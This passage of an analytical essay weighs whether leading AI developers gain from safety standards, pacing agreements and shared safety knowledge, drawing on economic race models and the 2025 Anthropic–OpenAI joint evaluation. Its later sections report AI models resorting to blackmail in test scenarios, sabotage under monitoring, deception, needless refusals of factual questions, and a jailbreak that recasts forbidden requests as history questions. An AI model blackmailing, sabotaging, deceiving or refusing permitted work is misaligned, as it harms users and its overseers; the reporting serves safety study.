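Common standards are closer to what the critics fear. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the basic mechanism. A firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs also rise. The rivals then sell less or charge more, which pushes up the market price. The firm profits if the price rises by more than its own costs. Unlike a firm that sells at a loss to bankrupt its competitors, it does not have to lose money first.

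In an invented example, a new safety standard costs the leader $0.20 per customer and the laggard $1.00, because the leader already does most of what the standard requires. If the market price rises by $0.50, the leader earns $0.30 more per customer and the laggard $0.50 less. If the price rises by only $0.10, the leader earns $0.10 less per customer. A leader that writes the standard can therefore still lose money on it.

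AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* applies a similar idea to AI and points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. This could happen without bad intent. The leaders have the most experience testing advanced models, so a sensible committee would probably start from their methods, and the laggards would have to do most of the adapting.

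Many of the likely costs are fixed, meaning they do not grow with the number of customers. Townhall's columnist argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits and a startup cannot. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, states that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, which is 40% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.4% for one earning $50 billion. The example is extreme, since Anthropic chose the arrangement and no proposed rule requires spending on that scale.

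A fixed cost such as an annual audit, unlike the costs in the $0.20 and $1.00 example, does not make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so an established laggard has little reason to raise its price. The leader benefits if the cost keeps new firms out or drives weak ones from the market, which is a greater risk for startups than for Meta or Amazon.

Gomez's main historical example is about this kind of exclusion. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, recognised three firms as official bond raters without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Gomez fears a similar closed list of approved AI evaluators. Because a government regulator created that barrier, the example is better evidence about official approval than about voluntary cooperation. Gomez also has a commercial interest,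 since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He does not want an unregulated industry, though. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he thinks solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

The usual reply to the argument about fixed costs is that rules can exempt small firms. Anthropic proposed such an exemption in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (calculations) and also meet one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an AI research budget above $1 billion a year. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents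 within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety law must crush startups, but it does not help the firms just above the limits. A company with $600 million in revenue would have the same duties as one with a hundred times as much, and it is a more plausible challenger to the leaders than a startup with ten employees. Anthropic also wants to move from measuring computing power to measuring capability, since dangerous models will probably need less computing in future. A capability limit could cover smaller developers unless the revenue and spending tests stayed in place.

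Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies to the critics that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. (The DMV is the US state office that licenses drivers.) But an industry can thrive with very few firms in it. Townhall's columnist notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

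Voluntary arrangements raise costs much less directly. A standard without legal force raises an outsider's costs only if customers, insurers or governments start to demand it. An exchange of warnings has an even weaker effect. It lowers the members' costs but leaves an excluded laggard's costs unchanged, so the laggard is worse off only relative to the members, unless it loses customers.

### Public trust and stricter law

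Leaders may also gain from being known as responsible. In the second essay, Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some safety practice, and that he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected that this was the reason. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and acknowledges that it works better for the leading company, by which he means that a leader has more influence over its rivals, not that it earns more.

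Amodei's account suggests that a safety reputation brings a leader staff and perhaps customers, at least until others copy the practice. But that reputation belongs to one company and comes from doing something its rivals do not. Consortium membership is a much weaker signal because every member can claim it. Anthropic and Meta can both cite the Frontier Model Forum, and the company with the poorer reputation probably gains more from the association. The leader also takes on a risk, since a serious failure at a weak member would embarrass the rest. Public trust therefore seems to me the least convincing argument that leaders gain most, at least when all members get the same recognition.

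One argument is that visible cooperation persuades legislators not to pass stricter laws. If so, every company those laws would have covered benefits, including outsiders that contributed nothing, although a leader with more business has more to protect.

The leaders' own conduct is mixed evidence on whether they are trying to avoid regulation. Stan reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight and later turned to a self-regulatory body, so the plan for SAFA may have been more a fallback than a way to avoid law. But Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. For that reason, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for federal minimum rules that states could exceed, according to InfoCom. In July,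 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that did not go as far as the version Anthropic had backed, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Not all legislators accept voluntary standards as a substitute for binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

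### Defending a lead together

The most serious charge is that leaders could use cooperation to stop competing with each other and to hold back everyone else. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that slow down together can keep their relative positions, including a lead that a company might lose by slowing down alone.

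Whether the leaders also keep their lead depends on who slows down. Townhall's columnist puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the leaders voluntarily halve their pace while the laggards continue at full speed. The laggards would gain half a month of progress every month and catch up in eight months. If a law halved everyone's pace instead, the laggards would need eight months rather than four to reach where the leaders are today, so the lead would grow in calendar time. Even then, the law might help laggards if they could go on copying published methods at the old speed.

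This explains why critics focus on the parts of Amodei's plan that would bind outsiders. He wants regulation to cover all US frontier companies. He also wants to block chip exports to China and take stronger measures against distillation, to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. These measures would also protect the commercial position of US leaders, whether or not he cares about that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow.

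However, the leaders have not acted as one bloc. In July, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as united against open models, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter that month supporting a permissive policy towards such models. Anthropic did not sign, according to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, although Amodei said he was not seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category.

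Ferguson's remarks a month before his warning also suggest that cooperation had not yet weakened competition. In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", pointing to near-weekly releases, and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By then the Frontier Model Forum had existed for three years and its information-sharing agreement for more than one. These remarks are consistent with his later warning, which concerned rules and exemptions that the companies did not yet have.

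Ownership complicates the division into leaders and laggards. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central. Both investors belong to the Frontier Model Forum and build their own models. If cooperation strengthens OpenAI or Anthropic, part of the gain goes to a fellow member whose own models may trail.

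### Sincere warnings and binding rules

Suspicion of the leaders often turns into an argument about motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Motives are hard to prove or disprove. The critic Nathan Calvin challenged Anthropic by listing its actions, including $500 billion in computing deals and the decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered with his own list, which Mowshowitz discusses and which included delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but notes that circumstances forced several of them.

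A developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still profit from the rules it proposes to prevent one, so who gains does not depend on whether the fear is sincere. Sincerity matters more for predicting which rules a leader will support when safety and profit conflict, and Amodei's November proposals are useful evidence on that question.

The proposed rules include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. This power would probably affect the leader first, since its models would be the first to reach the limits. According to InfoCom, companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Townhall's columnist had complained in September that Amodei's first essay ignored product liability, a burden that grows with what a product does and so falls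 more heavily on large companies.

Amodei also proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The wait would most set back the company whose unreleased models are best at this work. Anthropic plans to test a voluntary wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without any agreement that rivals would do the same.

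## The case that both gain because they share the danger

A leader can gain from helping a laggard even if the laggard teaches it nothing. If a laggard's model helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a hospital network, customers might lose trust in AI systems generally, legislators would probably write rules for every developer, and in the worst case the leader's own staff and investors would be harmed. A leader that helps prevent such an accident also protects itself, much as operators of nuclear power plants have done. The AI industry has already seen a milder version of this. An incident at a rival, OpenAI, was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for asking all the leading developers to slow down.

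On this view, both firms gain in absolute terms from sharing because both become less likely to suffer from a disaster. Either could still gain more than the other, depending on how much each has to lose and what the leader gives up by helping.

### The leader's rule for helping

Let Δp be the fall in the laggard's accident probability that the help brings about, L the leader's loss if the laggard has an accident, and M what the leader loses in market position by helping. The leader should help when

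Δp × L > M.

Suppose the leader's help would lower the laggard's accident probability from 4% to 3%, and the leader would lose 100 in an accident. The help is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the leader, so the leader should give it if it would lose less than 1 in market position by doing so. If an accident would destroy the leader's whole value, the leader should be willing to give up as much as 1% of that value to lower the probability by one point.

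M varies a lot with the kind of knowledge. It is small for a jailbreak warning and larger for a cheaper filter, which would let the rival cut its prices. The rule therefore predicts that leaders will share warnings more readily than methods, which fits the narrow scope of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

L can also be small or even negative. If a rival's chatbot embarrasses a client, some of the rival's customers may move to the leader. The shared-danger argument is therefore much stronger for disasters that would discredit or harm the whole industry than for ordinary failures.

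Now suppose the leader loses 0.4 to the laggard by helping. If each firm would lose 100 in an accident, the leader's net gain is 0.6 and the laggard's is 1.4. If the leader would lose 500 and the laggard only 50, the leader's net gain is 4.6 and the laggard's is 0.9. So a large company with a lot to protect can gain more from a rival's safety than the rival does.

The rule also shows why companies that face the same danger still help each other too little. If an accident would cause total losses of 1,000, the one-point fall in its probability is worth 10 to the world but only 1 to the leader. A leader that would lose 3 in market position by sharing the finding keeps it to itself. Where several companies could help, each may also wait for another to do it.

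Also, nobody can observe Δp. The 4% and 3% are invented, and because the disaster has never happened, no company could check whether its help had cut a rival's risk from one to the other. But a company can see the customers it loses, so a cautious manager would weigh a visible loss against a benefit that cannot be observed.

Formal models of AI races also assume that one competitor's disaster harms the rest. Most of them are about speed and capability, and they treat safety knowledge as something each competitor produces alone or gets from outside the race. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the rule, mainly because they show how the laggard and the leader might behave after safety knowledge is shared.

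### Racing and pacing between two firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises on its own at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, usually with a probability that grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

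Two patterns can be equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms that have reached the safety threshold move along it together and run no risk. If one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium and safety is not too far behind, the leader slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up.

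Whether firms can keep racing or keep pacing together depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous permanent racing is for firms that start at the threshold. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

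In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the follower will race forever, a leader that slows down gains a short safe period but loses its lead. Slowing is then worth slightly less to the leader than continuing to race (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its current profit). If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

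The follower hurries to catch up because it earns more as it improves. Only the frontier creates risk, so it adds no danger by hurrying while it is behind. The leader waits because its rival will limit its own pace only once the two are level. If the follower caught up more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to slow down at all.

The table shows who gains in the same example. It uses Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula to calculate each firm's expected discounted profit per unit of its own current profit.

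| | Both race forever | Leader waits, then both pace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.345 | 0.370 | 7% |
| Follower | 0.345 | 0.469 | 36% |

Both firms gain, but the follower's gain is between three and four times as large, even after allowing for the leader's current profit being about 35% higher. Both get safety, but the leader gives up its lead and the follower catches up. The leader gains only if the gap is small. With these values, once the gap exceeds about 0.29, waiting for the follower is worth less to the leader than racing forever.

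Neither firm in this model can share or withhold a safety finding, because the threshold rises by itself and is the same for both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar simplification in another two-player race, where both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It suggests, as an extension, letting each player choose how much to invest in safety research.

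In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates risk. A laggard's accident probability is zero, so the leader gains nothing by making it safer. Help matters only if it raises the common threshold or makes the leader itself safer, and some of that help could come from the laggard. Assuming that only the leader creates risk is reasonable if the main danger is losing control of systems with new abilities. It is much less reasonable for misuse, since criminals can do harm with a model that is a few months behind if its safeguards are weak. In Gray Swan's tests, for instance, planted malicious instructions succeeded far more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Google's Gemini 4 models.

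Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, since firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Suppose the hazard is 0.3 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, however far above, and α and β are unchanged. When g is 0.5, the lower cutoff is 0.5, so the firms can only race. When g is 0.8, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, so racing and pacing are both possible. When g is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A consortium that sped up safety research for everyone could therefore move two firms from racing to pacing.

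The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually with distance, because faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous. In that case Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

### Three labs that each add to the danger

Gan's model is closer to the leader's rule because every lab contributes to the risk. In the model, three equal labs work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%.

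These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the reward for speed so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. If he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%, so the benefit of coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

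A racing lab gains by arriving early and counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule while its rivals respond as they like, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

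Immediate publication of all capability findings would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule, partly because each lab's research would advance a frontier they all share, so each would take account of all the danger it added. Gan notes that publication in practice would fall short of this. A delay before release restores a head start, labs can keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

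This result is about shared capability knowledge. A safety-sharing consortium is quite different, since its rules try to keep capability findings out of the exchange and the reward for arriving first remains. Labs in Gan's game cannot share safety findings with each other.

His payoff formula can still give a value for a shared finding. Suppose a finding cuts one rival's hazard by a tenth and changes nothing else. The probability that all three labs escape catastrophe rises from 25% to 26.2%, which raises the expected value of each lab's stake by 4.7%. The lab that shared the finding would still gain even if doing so also brought the rival's arrival forward by as much as three months. Sharing looks worthwhile here because the danger is so high. If the starting probability of catastrophe were 25%, the same finding would raise the value of each stake by only about 1%.

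### Knowing what rivals can do

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also covers capabilities of concern, so its members may learn how advanced their rivals are. That knowledge could increase the shared danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the best-known argument for this.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precaution and otherwise causes a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, between 0 and 1, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

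The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams under three assumptions about what they know.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a weak team then cannot tell that it needs to gamble. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team takes just enough risk to stop the weaker one from profitably overtaking it. It can be careful if the gap is large, but it gives up most of its precautions if the gap is small. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only in the second row, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

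Later work is more favorable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Revealing capabilities usually lowers the overall risk. The exception, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

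Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness helps. They extend their model so that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build in secret before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Much of the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from timing. Teams in the older model choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms in the newer model keep responding to each other, so they can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up.

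None of this work models shared safety knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a leader that is sure to win gains nothing from making the others safer.

### When laggards gamble

The leader's rule most favours helping when the laggard is about to do something reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when that happens by modelling two states that compete over a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

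A laggard gambles when losing would be bad for it and its less advanced technology still has a decent chance of winning. If losing is tolerable or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it holds back until it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are neck and neck do not risk cheating. Those who are somewhat behind know they can still win, but only by cutting corners.

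Catching up lowers the danger when a laggard is gambling, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better, but it raises the danger when the laggard would otherwise have stayed out. A leader therefore cannot assume that it becomes safer whenever the gap narrows.

The model concerns great powers, whose incentives differ from those of companies. Losing a market is less frightening than losing a war, so a company has less reason to risk a disaster to win. But a company that will go bankrupt if it loses the race has little more to fear from a disaster, because its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. On that reasoning, the most dangerous laggard would be a company with a good AI model and very little money left.

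*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain that would stop the laggard from racing at all. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states share civilian nuclear technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. A leader that paid the laggard instead would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard knows this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

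When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has no need to make a deal, and a laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop competing. The rivals in this model share general technical knowledge rather than safety knowledge in particular. Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety, though they expect that a laggard that stops competing would also feel less pressure to neglect safety.

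### Helping the stronger or the weaker firm

Jensen and colleagues ask which competitor an outsider should help to make a disaster less likely. In their model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning, and in the main version any firm can cause a disaster that hurts all of them. The outsider can make computing power cheaper for one firm but cannot make it spend the saving on safety, so this is a general subsidy, unlike a gift of safety knowledge.

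The answer depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers a firm's safety by about 1% unless it spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues compare two firms, one twice as productive as the other at turning computing power into performance, and halve the price of computing power for one or both.

When θ is low, helping the less productive firm is better. Both firms are willing to invest in safety, and helping the more productive one would widen the gap and push the other to cut corners. When θ is moderately high, helping the more productive firm is better. Both firms are then reluctant to spend on safety, and the less productive one would keep cutting corners even with a subsidy. A larger lead eases the competitive pressure on the more productive firm, which uses part of its advantage to be more careful. When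 θ is very high, helping neither firm is safest, unless the subsidy to one is large enough to put the other out of contention.

Jensen and colleagues consider a high θ more likely. If they are right, a modest general subsidy would improve safety more if it went to the capability leader, which counts against the idea that closing gaps is always safer. The case for helping the firm that leads on safety is less clear. Helping a firm that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its rival often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival responds by cutting corners. These results come from solving the model at many parameter values, not from a general proof.

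Whether sharing knowledge between the firms would make them safer is a question that Jensen and colleagues leave to future work.

### Whether cheaper safety makes laggards faster

The main objection to the shared-danger argument is that a laggard may use a leader's help to move faster. If safety takes fewer resources, the laggard can put the rest into capability, or release a model it would otherwise have held back. Δp in the leader's rule therefore has to be the fall in accident probability after the laggard has adjusted.

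In Jensen and colleagues' model, the benefit can easily disappear. A firm with a safety level of 24 has odds of 24 to 1 against causing a disaster, which is a 4% probability. A finding that makes its safety work a third more productive raises the level to 32 and lowers the probability to 3%, as in the earlier example. If the firm then improves performance without spending more on safety, the probability returns to 4% once performance has risen by a third if θ is 1, by about 15% if θ is 2, or by 78% if θ is 0.5. These calculations do not show how much a firm would actually raise its performance.

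Gan's model gives an estimate of that, although it concerns the speed of a whole industry. He varies how much knowledge a month of safety research produces, which is roughly what successful sharing would increase, and lets the racing labs choose their speed again.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs did not speed up | Share of computing power that racing labs put into capability research | Risk after labs speed up |
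|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs do speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, but better safety research still lowers the risk at every level in the table. If a single laggard behaved the same way, help that would have cut its accident probability from 4% to 3% would cut it to about 3.3%, and would be worth 0.7 to the leader instead of 1. The laggard's extra speed would also raise M, so the leader would give up more for a smaller benefit.

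Stafford and colleagues find that help can even raise the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, the outcome depends on the chance of a disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful technology. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys it, even when they are level, and if it is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to just under 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying everything they can. Safety improvements are also less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because desperate competitors take the risk either way.

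The objection depends heavily on what the laggard was doing before it received help. If its model is already on the market, a warning about a jailbreak makes that model safer and gives the company little reason to speed up. If the company is holding a model back because it cannot control it, a partial fix may persuade the company to release the model. AI developers do hold models back, as when Anthropic delayed its Mythos model and Google at first released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

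Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made enough progress to reduce the risk substantially. That advice suits a new safeguard for an unreleased model, but it works poorly for a known flaw in a released model because attackers can use the flaw while the leader waits.

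## What passes between developers, and who can use it

Who gains when developers share safety knowledge depends partly on what they share. A warning about a flaw in a released model may take a rival an afternoon to act on and add nothing to its sales. A method for training better-behaved models may require a large team and a lot of computing power, but it may also make the rival's product more attractive. Most of what developers share falls into four kinds: warnings about attacks and weaknesses, results of testing a rival's model, tests and datasets, and safeguards or training methods.

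### Warnings about attacks and weaknesses

Threat indicators are probably the easiest safety knowledge to pass on. An indicator might be a pattern of behaviour that identifies a group of fake accounts. Another company can look for that pattern in its own logs, which requires a security team but almost no computing power and doesn't make a model more capable. Indicators become less useful as attackers change their methods, so a company that is slow to act on them gains little.

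Other developers can use records of known weaknesses almost as easily, because models from different companies often fail in the same way. In safety tests from the summer of 2025, OpenAI (2025) reworded forbidden requests as questions about the past, an attack that OpenAI and Anthropic could have warned each other about in one sentence. It often worked on OpenAI's own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though o3 resisted it better, and it was the most effective attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

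That sentence would not have fixed the problem. A company has to teach its model to recognise a harmful request in many forms without making it refuse ordinary history questions, which takes people who know how to train models. A firm without them can block the wording in the warning and little else. Absorptive capacity therefore matters even for simple warnings, although a firm with weak safeguards probably has more weaknesses to fix.

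### The joint evaluation of August 2025

In a joint exercise in June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. The exercise covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each company compared the other's models with its own. Each used the other's API, the interface through which outside programmers reach a model, and each relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its models.

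| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Simulated users ask for help with harmful acts | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily; o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in the same conversations | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
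| Anthropic | Sabotage while another model watches | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the test's tools better |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 jailbreak variations | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 answered far more, with more correct answers and more errors |
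| OpenAI | 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least; almost no difference between the companies |

Neither company meant these figures as a precise ranking, partly because many of the tests were developed around one company's models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known flaws in Claude. Its software for running conversations also suited Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had developed nearly all its deception tests by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and its automatic grader marked some politely worded refusals by Claude as failures. A developer can therefore run a test on another company's model within minutes and still get errors that only an experienced tester would notice.

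Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own best public models or better on most tests, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, especially at resisting misuse. OpenAI took much of this as confirmation, since it was already working on the problems Anthropic found, such as misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and o3's results supported its emphasis on models that reason before they answer. It also valued the more unusual scenarios, such as those in which a model might act as a whistleblower, because its usual tests didn't cover them. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools.

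Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.1 significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and OpenAI reported gains on both in GPT-5. But neither company attributed a particular improvement to the other's findings. GPT-5 came out in early August, weeks after the tests, so most of its training had probably finished before OpenAI saw the results.

Each firm was behind on something. OpenAI had more to fix in how its general-purpose models handled harmful requests, and Anthropic had more to fix in how often its models declined to answer factual questions. The exercise is weaker evidence about real laggards, because both firms were among the most advanced developers. Bowman and colleagues concluded that such close coordination takes a lot of organising and often requires skill with unfamiliar models, so they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.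 OpenAI, however, found the tests straightforward to run. If Anthropic's view is closer to right, a small laggard would struggle to test a leader's model well, but it could still benefit from having a leader test the laggard's model.

### The proposed agreement of 2026

The two companies later discussed testing each other's models under contract, as The Information first reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described a legally binding agreement, still under negotiation, that would let each company test the other's commercial models through the API without keeping the resulting data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that the agreement did not cover unreleased models and that it was unclear whether the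 companies had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a summary from *The AI Daily Brief* that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This report is third-hand and weak evidence that the deal collapsed. But neither company appears to have announced a signing since, so the agreement was probably still unsigned in early December 2026.

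Ehsan suggests that a company might back out because a tester learns where its rival's model breaks and collects outputs it could use for distillation. The reported terms would have limited the distillation risk, since paying customers can already query a released model and neither side could keep the data.

Liability is a harder problem, because a rival's written warning may become evidence in a lawsuit if the company then releases the model. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both firms, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". The firm with the most flaws would receive the most warnings, so a safety laggard could have a legal reason to avoid the knowledge it most needs.

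Musk nevertheless proposed in September that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He said his rivals had not accepted. xAI has a failing grade for safety practice, so it might well have received more useful findings than it gave. The Chinese companies are outside the Frontier Model Forum, and the plan would have given them their first access to the leaders' testing skill.

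### Tests that anyone can use

Publishing a test also makes it available to firms that no leading developer would choose as a partner. Anthropic has released its blackmail scenarios, its sabotage test SHADE-Arena, and Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source framework that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

Weaker developers use shared safety material. The safety tests DeepSeek reported for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025 included attack prompts that Anthropic had published in 2022. DeepSeek still failed the *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, so the tests were evidently a small part of what it would need to catch up. Companies rarely say how they use a rival's tools internally, so such use may be more common than this one example suggests.

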